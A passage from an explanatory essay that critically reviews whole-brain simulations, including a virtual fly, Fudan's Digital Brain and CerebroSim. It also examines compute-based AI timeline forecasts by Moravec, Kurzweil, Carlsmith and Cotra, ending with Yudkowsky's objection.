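| Walking | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two neurons linked to steering | A hand-chosen rule for how sharply to turn, and the trained leg movements |
| Grooming | The route from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that trigger grooming | Virtual dust that activates the touch neurons, and the controllers that move the forelegs |
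| Feeding | The route from taste neurons to MN9 | The rules connecting the virtual food and proboscis to those neurons |
| Seeing | The connections of the visual neurons | Parameters trained on film clips; vision had little effect on what the fly did |

The connectome therefore helped determine what the fly did, while other software calculated how to move its legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, and the program used only a handful. Eon Systems calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative" and says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The 91% accuracy of Shiu and colleagues is for the model without a body, so it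 does not measure how accurate the virtual fly is.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that a convincing walk can reveal little about the brain behind it. The team connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding the network for imitating real flies.

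The model walked very realistically, even though it used the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. Brunton and colleagues kept the worm's connections fixed and trained only the network that controlled the legs. They argue that a randomly wired network would have done just as well as the connectome. They deliberately built a model that they call "scientifically meaningless".

The criticism applies most directly to how Eon's fly walks. It applies less to when the fly eats or grooms, because the signals for those behaviors follow routes that Shiu and colleagues had tested in living flies. A useful next experiment would be to shuffle the virtual fly's connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did for the model without a body. If the fly still found its food and ate it, the specific wiring would explain little of that behavior.

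### A map that reaches the muscles

Modellers can rely less on trained controllers if they map the nerve cord, which controls much of the movement of a fly's legs and wings. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's brain and cord that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. It suggests that many local circuits control behaviour together, rather than a single centre in the brain. If so, replacing the cord with a trained controller removes some of the circuits that produce the behaviour.

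On 3 September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google Research and their partners released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons of nearly 11,700 types. It covers the central brain, the visual lobes and the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

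Within two weeks, hobbyists had connected the map to games including *Minecraft*, *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, in which players slice blocks in time to music. Huxiu reports that these demonstrations combine the fly's wiring with rules that people designed. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* model had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of visual input.

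A consumer graphics card can now run a more complete simulation. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one that has all 166,700 neurons, uses the constants from Shiu and colleagues, and runs 1.46 times faster than real time. A webcam provides its vision, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors send signals back to the simulated fly's sense of balance. But the program reduces the activity of the leg neurons to one speed for the left side and one for the right, and the machine's mechanism produces the steps. Even with the nerve cord included, the builder had to decide how the neurons' signals would control a machine unlike a fly's body.

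### Why measurements are the main limit

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Modellers rarely have a wiring diagram and recordings from the same animal, and existing wiring diagrams lack much of the molecular information needed to determine how each synapse behaves. Recording an undisturbed brain may not be enough either, because several sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Stimulating or silencing particular neurons, as researchers have done in the worm, is a better way to distinguish between those sets.

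The five researchers who wrote the paper work in this field and would benefit from more funding for it. One of them, Shiu, is also on Eon's team. However, the shortcomings of the worm models support their conclusion better than a survey could.

Researchers have made faster progress on mapping brains than on recording them. According to Schons, recordings of individual neurons cover about half of the worm's nervous system and 80% of a young zebrafish's, but only about 1% of the fruit fly's and 2% of a mouse's. The fly has a complete wiring map but very few recordings to go with it, while researchers are still reconstructing the zebrafish's wiring.

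Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from a brain has grown about 100-fold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured. At the rate they cite, 3-fold every two years, peak computing speed would have grown about 11,000-fold over the same 17 years. A forecaster who uses the growth in computing to predict a working brain model is assuming that the measurements will keep up.

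The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 for small animals, or roughly $14 million for a fly's brain. But Schons puts the figure for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron, so mapping a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost over $70 billion. He thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

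Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. They want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals and find out which details a model needs. The people planning a mouse or human model would then at least know, before spending the money, what they have to measure.

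## Simulations with as many neurons as the human brain

Several teams have built models with as many neurons as a human brain, without detailed measurements of a real one. They took the broad layout from brain scans, which can show how much grey matter lies in each small block of tissue and roughly how many fibres run between blocks. They filled in the rest with averages and random numbers.

In 2013 the largest simulations of this kind were still far smaller than the human brain. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes how a team led by Markus Diesmann simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test its software, NEST, and the new Japanese supercomputer, and did not expect to learn anything about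 the brain. Each synapse between excitatory neurons had 24 bytes of memory so that it could change, and the whole simulation used about a petabyte.

Diesmann said that the network represented 1% of the human brain, and that exascale computers, "hopefully available within the next decade", would be able to simulate all of it. The 1% must refer to synapses, assuming a brain has about 10¹⁵ of them, because the network's 1.73 billion neurons are 2% of the usual count. The difference matters for judging later runs because they reached the human number of neurons long before the human number of synapses.

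The cerebellum was the easiest part to complete. It has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only about 85 synapses per neuron, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The paper's survey of earlier work includes a simulation of a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which also ran on the K computer.

### Fudan University's Digital Brain

Lu and Zeng belong to a group at Fudan University in Shanghai that later simulated the whole brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. *Nature Computational Science* published the final version in December 2024. The model simulates the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author (a different Feng from the first author of CerebroSim).

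The team divided Feng's brain into 23,863 voxels, cubes three millimetres on a side. It gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which put about 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. The team used diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. Fewer than 1% of voxel pairs were connected. These scans do not show which way a fibre carries signals, so the team had to make assumptions about direction. It also treated all long-range connections as excitatory. It based the wiring between layers within each cortical voxel on measurements from the visual cortex of cats.

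A neuron in the model's cortex receives about 1,000 synapses on average, and one in the cerebellum about 100. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections between neurons, half the published number of synapses. The published number is probably double because every connection acts through two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow, and Lu and colleagues count each as a synapse. They acknowledge that a real neuron can receive as many as 10,000 synapses.

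Each synapse has a fixed, random weight between 0 and 1. Spikes arrive without the delays that occur in real nerve fibres.

The simulation ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), and much of the work went into reducing the traffic between them. Filling the GPUs with neurons in order would have overloaded some of the links, so the team put neurons that communicate heavily with each other on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic by up to half. The team also sorted the GPUs into groups. Each GPU sends spikes meant for another group to a "bridge" GPU in its own group, which forwards them. With about 118 groups of 118, each GPU needs a few hundred links at most, compared with 14,011 if every GPU communicated directly with every other.

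The model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired at 7 Hz on average, 79 seconds at 15 Hz and 119 seconds at 30 Hz. To check the software, the team ran a small test network both inside the full model and separately on ordinary processors. The test network's spikes occurred at the same milliseconds in both runs.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), an independent commentary from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the run as an important computational milestone. Wang and Aimone write that it was the first at this scale both to use measured biology and to attempt a cognitive task, but they caution that its experiments only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

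### How the team fitted the model to a scan

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Feng lay at rest in the scanner for just over five minutes while it recorded 400 images, one every 0.8 seconds. To compare the model with these images, the team used standard equations to convert the simulated firing in each voxel into the blood signal a scanner would detect.

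It then adjusted the model with an ensemble Kalman filter, a method that weather forecasters also use. The program runs many copies of the model with slightly different settings, and each copy predicts the next scan reading. If the copies predict 1.0 on average for some voxel and the scanner reads 1.3, the filter moves the copies part of the way towards 1.3. If the copies with stronger excitatory synapses predicted higher readings, it also strengthens those synapses. The filter repeats this for every image.

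The filter could not adjust synapses individually because 400 images of 23,863 voxels provide only about 9.5 million readings, while the full model has 49.5 trillion parameters, about five million per reading. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that all neurons of one type in the same voxel or layer draw their sensitivity to incoming spikes from one distribution, and they estimated only the distributions. With eight types of neuron in each cortical voxel and two in every other voxel, there are about 165,000 groups, which average half a million neurons each in the full model.

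Even this fitting required too much computation with 86 billion neurons, so the team fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. It then built the full model by drawing new neurons and synapses from the same map and fitted distributions. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks built this way gave highly consistent scan signals.

That is a practical success because nobody has to repeat the fitting at full size. It also means this scan gives little reason to prefer the full model. If a network with 200 million neurons produces nearly the same signals as one with 430 times as many, researchers cannot tell from the signals what the extra neurons contribute.

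### A correlation of 0.93 at rest and 0.53 in a task

At rest, the correlation between the model's signals and Feng's, averaged over all voxels, was 0.93, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. This is not strong evidence that the model works like Feng's brain, because the filter used each reading from the scan to correct the model as it ran. The corrected signals lagged slightly behind the real ones, so the team shifted them by two images, or 1.6 seconds, which gave the highest average correlation. A program that copied the scan 1.6 seconds late would have scored 1 after the same shift. The result does show that the filter can steer a very large network of spiking neurons, which is hard to do, but not that the network would have produced those signals by itself.

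The task was a better test. In each of 30 trials, one of the researchers looked at a picture for three seconds in the scanner and then rated how pleasant it was from 0 to 10. The team had no suitable way to turn an image into input for such a large model, so it instead took the person's scan signals from the primary visual cortex, where visual information first reaches the cortex, and calculated what currents would make the simulated visual cortex produce the same signals. The match in that region was 0.98. The team then injected these currents and let the activity spread through the rest of the simulated brain, which kept its resting-state settings.

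| Part of the brain | Correlation with the person's scan |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex, which received the input | 0.98 |
| Cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Brain-wide average | 0.53 |
| Structures beneath the cortex | 0.37 |
| Brainstem | 0.35 |

The 0.53 is more informative than the 0.93 because most of the simulated brain was no longer following its own scan. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex also matched better, as expected if signals spread along the fibres the scanner found. But activity in different parts of a brain tends to rise and fall together, and a much simpler model could have passed the visual signal along the same fibres. The team could find out what 86 billion neurons add by running the same test on a model with a single equation for each region, like those the Human Brain Project developed for people with epilepsy.

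The team also used the simulation to predict the ratings, and the predictions correlated with the real ones at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. These predictions came from a separate statistical model, which the researchers trained to estimate ratings from the person's real brain activity and then applied to the simulated activity. They do not describe keeping back any trials for testing. The information about the pictures had also passed through a real visual cortex before it reached the simulation. By contrast, Spaun, with 2.5 million neurons, could process an image and draw its own answer.

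### Does a larger model resemble the brain more closely?

In separate experiments, the Fudan group tested whether larger models match brain scans more closely. It modeled the cortex and the structures beneath it, without the cerebellum, in versions with between 50 million and 20 billion neurons. The researchers fitted only the thalamus to a resting scan and measured how closely the rest of the model matched the scan. The match improved as they added neurons and as they increased the number of synapses per neuron from 20 to 100. With 20 billion neurons, the average correlation was 0.62.

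This is the closest brain modellers have come to a curve that relates a model's size to its quality. However, part of the improvement is statistical, because a voxel's scan signal reflects the average activity of its neurons, and averages over more neurons are less noisy. The smallest version had about 3,000 neurons per voxel and the largest over a million. If the neurons' random fluctuations were independent, the noise in the average would be 20 times smaller in the largest version, which would raise the correlation even if the extra neurons did nothing new. The group accepts that this explains some of the effect but not all, and points out that the match also improved in regions it had not fitted. The gains levelled off as the model grew.

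Another result suggests that better data can improve a simulation more than adding neurons. With one billion neurons and input through the thalamus alone, the correlation was 0.49. When the researchers also fitted four other regions involved in sensing the state of the body, it rose to 0.67, higher than in a version with 20 times as many neurons and input only through the thalamus. Some of that gain was automatic, because the filter was now matching more of the brain directly.

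The match also depended on anatomy, and became steadily worse as the group replaced more of the long-range connections with connections between neighbouring voxels. In the picture task, when the group cut the links from the primary visual cortex to the two main visual pathways, the correlation in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fell from 0.49 to 0.41. Cutting the links to movement areas instead made little difference. These experiments are good evidence that the scanned map contains something real about how activity spreads through the brain. But they measure only how closely the model resembles a scan, and a model could resemble a resting brain almost perfectly without being able to do anything.

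### CerebroSim

CerebroSim has the same number of neurons as the Digital Brain and about twice as many synapses (100 trillion). Feng and colleagues ran it in 2026 on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, which had just entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in first place. Its design is similar to Fudan's, with point neurons, fixed random weights and a layout based on brain scans.

Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates its synapses from a seed. The seed depends on the neuron's identity, so the same neuron always gets the same targets, weights and delays.

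CerebroSim used the hardware about as efficiently as such a program can. It sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. According to TOP500, the whole LineShine machine reaches 80% of its peak on the standard benchmark, but it reached only 0.8%, or 22 petaFLOP/s, on HPCG, a benchmark limited mainly by memory access. CerebroSim's low percentage therefore reflects the kind of problem more than the quality of the programming.

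The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds. At the sustained speed, that amounts to roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train a frontier language model. Feng and colleagues do not report how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so readers cannot calculate how much slower than real time the model ran.

Feng and colleagues also show very little of what the model did. They give only two plots of spikes, from 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch, or about one in every 15 million neurons in the model. One plot represents a normal brain, with steady firing in every layer. The other represents epilepsy, with more irregular and clustered firing. They do not compare either plot with recordings from people, and they mention an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking networks and functional MRI. The Fudan group tested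 its model much more thoroughly, although its headline correlation makes the model look better than it is.

The rest of the paper is mostly about computing, and as computing it is impressive. The whole-brain model ran nearly four times as fast on four times as many nodes. Feng and colleagues hope that researchers will use the program to study brain disorders and eventually to screen drugs.

### How the runs compare with IBM's forecast

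IBM's 2009 forecast concerned a whole human cortex running in nearly real time by 2019. The later runs had more neurons, but they fell short of the forecast in other ways:

| | K computer | Digital Brain | CerebroSim | IBM's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.73 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion | About 20 billion, cortex only |
| Synapses | 10.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
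| Synapses per neuron | 6,000 | 560 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Memory | 1 PB | 0.22 PB | 10.6 PB | 4 PB |
| Peak speed (exaFLOP/s) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.2 | About 1 |
| Times slower than real time | 2,400 | 65 to 119 | Not reported | About 1 |

From the K computer simulation to the Digital Brain, the number of neurons rose 50-fold but the number of synapses rose less than fivefold. Synapses take up most of the memory and message traffic, so the Fudan team could simulate 86 billion neurons with less than a quarter of the K computer's memory. The low average number of synapses per neuron is partly realistic, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and have few synapses. But the team acknowledges that 1,000 per neuron is too few for the cortex.

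The size forecast clearly came true for neurons, but whether it came true for synapses depends on the estimate of how many the human brain has. *1014* (Modha, 2012) cites two estimates, 60 trillion and 240 trillion. CerebroSim's count falls between them, but is only a tenth of the 10¹⁵ that Diesmann seems to have assumed. IBM's Compass run had passed 100 trillion synapses in 2012, though it simulated a chip design.

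Real-time simulation remains further away than IBM expected. The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time on a machine with a peak of 0.15 exaFLOP/s. If speed grew in proportion to the hardware, it would need about 10 exaFLOP/s to run in real time, or about 41 exaFLOP/s with the 200 trillion synapses that IBM had in mind. The second figure is rough, as is the first, but it is close to the 31 exaFLOP/s implied by the Compass run and far above IBM's estimate of about 1 exaFLOP/s. Lu and colleagues think that neuromorphic machines, such as SpiNNaker 2 and Intel's Loihi, may eventually run models of this size but currently lack the hardware and would struggle with the brain's irregular long-range connections.

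Memory is less of an obstacle than it was. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that JUPITER, a European exascale machine, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is about the size of a human cortex, with 5,000 synapses per neuron. Diesmann is a co-author, so his group now has a detailed estimate to support his 2013 forecast, at least for the cortex. The researchers tested this kind of scaling on a network with random connections, like the one on the K computer.

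Wang and Aimone reach a similar conclusion from the Fudan run. The simulation had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's speed, so they consider today's largest computers "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse. They ask whether the brain's complexity will now be a bigger problem than its size. Adding learning and branching dendrites would increase the computation required by an amount they can only guess at, and neurons might then take more computation to simulate than synapses.

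### What 100 trillion random weights lack

A neuron might have 1,000 synapses, each with a random weight between 0 and 1, as in the Digital Brain. Picture A might make 100 of its inputs fire, and picture B a different 100. For either picture, the weights of the active synapses would add up to 50, give or take 3. The neuron would respond almost identically to both, so its spikes would give the neurons that receive them very little information about which picture appeared.

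If the same 1,000 weights are rearranged so that the 100 largest are on A's synapses and the 100 smallest are on B's, picture A produces a total of about 95 and picture B about 5. With a threshold of 50, the neuron fires for A but not for B. The average and spread of the weights have not changed, so a modeller who measured only those two things, as the designers of large simulations usually have to, could not tell the neuron that recognises A from the one that recognises nothing.

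Learning has to find a useful set of weights for all the neurons together, because what one neuron should detect depends on what the others do with its spikes. Random draws are extremely unlikely to produce such a set. Even the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues almost never responded correctly to sugar after they shuffled its connection strengths.

A simple test of whether a brain model's weights store anything learned is to redraw them all at random. Running CerebroSim with a different seed would generate 100 trillion new weights and should produce much the same plots of spikes. No individual weight matters to the result, so the weights cannot store a memory or a skill. A trained language model would produce gibberish if a developer replaced its weights with random ones that had the same average and spread.

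The number of synapses is also a misleading measure of how much information CerebroSim contains about the human brain. Most of what its designers took from scans is in the map of connections between 19,968 voxels. The map has at most 400 million entries, or one for every 250,000 synapses, and most of them are probably zero, as they are in Fudan's map. A random number generator supplies the remaining detail. A larger computer could generate ten times as many synapses from the same map without adding any information about the brain.

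Models with random weights can still be useful. With the right wiring, the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues could predict which neurons respond more strongly to light or to dark even when its parameters were random. Some questions about disease may also depend mainly on averages. A seizure involves a breakdown in the balance between excitation and inhibition across huge numbers of neurons, which a model with random weights might reproduce. Feng and colleagues chose epilepsy as their example and do not claim that their model thinks.

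A shortage of memory probably didn't keep Feng and colleagues from including plasticity. At the K computer's 24 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses need 2.4 petabytes, and the nodes they used have 10.6 petabytes in total, although the program needs some of that for other data. Storing the weights would only make it possible for them to change. The modellers would also need a learning rule that works across the whole brain, a body or a stream of data for the model to learn from, and a great deal of time, since one hour of practice would take nearly three days at the Digital Brain's best speed.

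## Forecasts that date machine intelligence by the brain's computing power

Some forecasters avoid having to measure a brain's wiring and synaptic weights by estimating only how much computing it does per second. They extrapolate the price of computers to predict when machines will match that rate, and date machine intelligence to around then. They also assume that researchers will write the necessary software or that a computer will find it through training, and most of the dispute over their dates is about that assumption.

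### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took it from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The optic nerve has a million fibres. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

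1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for a whole brain.

That last step compares volumes. Moravec's neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have produced an answer 100 times lower. He estimated that computer performance was doubling every 12 months, so using volume pushed his forecast almost seven years later. He supported the higher figure with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he assigned to the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence.

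Moravec based his date on the price of computing. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person does cheaply. So he asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, and his curve put that in the 2020s. The hardware arrived on time, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 and performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second.

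The card did not give its buyers human-level machine intelligence. The AI systems that advanced most in the 2020s learned on machines thousands of times larger. Moravec partly foresaw this, though he left the computing used for training out of his forecast. He expected learning to matter more as computers grew, and he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, training programs that people would then copy into many robots.

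In an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to set the pace of AI research. If it was the median researcher's, he pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. Twenty years later, AI companies did roughly the first of these, giving supercomputers to a few people.

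### Estimates from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a speed he expected a $1,000 computer to reach around 2020. Most of the difference from Moravec's estimate comes from the rate of 200 calculations per second, since neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second.

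Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He allowed the years after 2020 for developing the software, which he expected to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. He did not derive that interval from an equation. Brain modellers have not produced the software, so if 2029 turns out to be about right, it will be because language models succeeded without reverse-engineering the brain.

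Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a separate figure for each level of detail. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used its tables alongside other estimates and asked how much computing it would take to run a simulated brain through an 18-year childhood:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Total for 18 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's method | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²² |
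| Neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Median of the estimates Carey used | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| The brain's metabolism, molecule by molecule type | 10²⁵ | 6 × 10³³ |

The second row is 10¹¹ neurons times 1.2 million operations each. Carey gives the product as 10¹⁸, which is about eight times too high, but this error is small compared with the table's range of more than eleven orders of magnitude.

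The largest training run Carey knew of, for the Go program AlphaGo Zero, used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That equaled the brain's computation over nine childhoods by the lowest estimate of its computing power, but was 36 billion times too little for even one childhood by the highest. Forecasters therefore had to choose an estimate before they could give a date, and computer prices couldn't help them choose.

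Carey's analysis also shows how badly a short hardware trend can mislead. The largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012, and another 3.5 years of that growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2022. Google's language model PaLM, which came out that spring, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several hundred times less. Carey had warned that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, but it ended before the money ran out.

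Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt at a single range in 2020, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method generalises Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up.
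- The limit method starts from the brain's 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also a ceiling on its operations.
- The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, works from how much information the brain's parts can send one another.

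*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) treats 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as the most compelling of these results. Carlsmith presents such figures as enough computing power, rather than the minimum, for someone who had the right software. He adds that the software may be very hard to create.

### Cotra's model, step by step

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, noticed that Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized network but not the computation needed to train it. Her 2020 draft report estimates when somebody will be able to afford the training compute for a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, summarised the calculation.

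It begins with the FLOP that training would take using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several biological anchors and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it equates with training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
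| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

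The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they differ only in the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* compares a slot machine, where the answer takes a second, with starting a company, where it might take ten years. Cotra assumed a network of about 10¹⁵ parameters, each needing about ten operations per "subjective second", the time a person would take to process the same data. Scaling laws from earlier machine learning projects then gave a training cost of

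H × 10³⁰ FLOP

where H is the horizon in subjective seconds. A horizon of nine hours is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, so the cost is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the medium-horizon median. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion, and she named this as the largest uncertainty in the report.

Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the required FLOP every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

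If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every 2.5 years, the three trends give 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, or annual growth of about 2.5 times. Five years of algorithmic progress since 2020 make the 2025 run equivalent to one four times as large using 2020 algorithms, or 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 19 million times larger than that, a gap of 24 doublings, which takes almost 19 years to close and gives a date of about 2044.

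For any year, the model's probability is the share of the combined distribution that a developer could afford by then. It was about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. Counting up from the anchor that needs the least compute, the weights total 30% before the medium-horizon network and 60% once it is included, so the halfway point lies within that anchor, a little above its median. The calculation gave a median year of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

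Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She explains that she had lowered her requirements for the model, and hardly any of the revision came from biology. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because that research would then produce the remaining capabilities. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She also gave real weight to the possibility that language models would only need to be scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon near one second.

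### The lifetime anchor against real training runs

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. The middle of Carlsmith's range is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is almost exactly 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers passed that mark years ago. The GPT figures from GPT-4 onwards are Epoch AI estimates, which *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) quotes from an answer by the AI model Claude:

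| Language model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | More than 100 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 |

By June 2025 more than 30 models had used over 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year after GPT-4.5, they would have reached 1 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. This is an extrapolation, and a newer model does not always use a bigger training run, as GPT-5 shows. AI companies could afford a run of that size, which would cost $3 to $5 billion at Cotra's price for 2025. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

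Training PaLM took two and a half times as much computing as a brain is estimated to do during a human upbringing, yet PaLM was plainly less capable than an adult. The more likely explanation is that the machines learned less from each operation. AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which Carey converts to about 300 years of play at an hour a game. It is less likely that the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain is too low, because even the top of Carlsmith's range gives 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime, and GPT-4.5's training used more than that. The lifetime figure also leaves out whatever evolution has built into people's brains.

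Cotra expected this. She set the median for the lifetime hypothesis at 10²⁸ FLOP rather than 10²⁴, partly because human designs usually do worse than nature's, and still gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%. If algorithms have improved about threefold a year since 2020, training GPT-4.5 took the equivalent of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2020 standards. That exceeds even her adjusted median, but GPT-4.5 did not cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

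### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computing power a task needs depends on the algorithm, and that nobody expects AI to use the brain's algorithm. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect AI to need the same number of operations per second as the brain. He added that the computing power required falls as researchers understand more, so there is no fixed threshold for hardware to cross.

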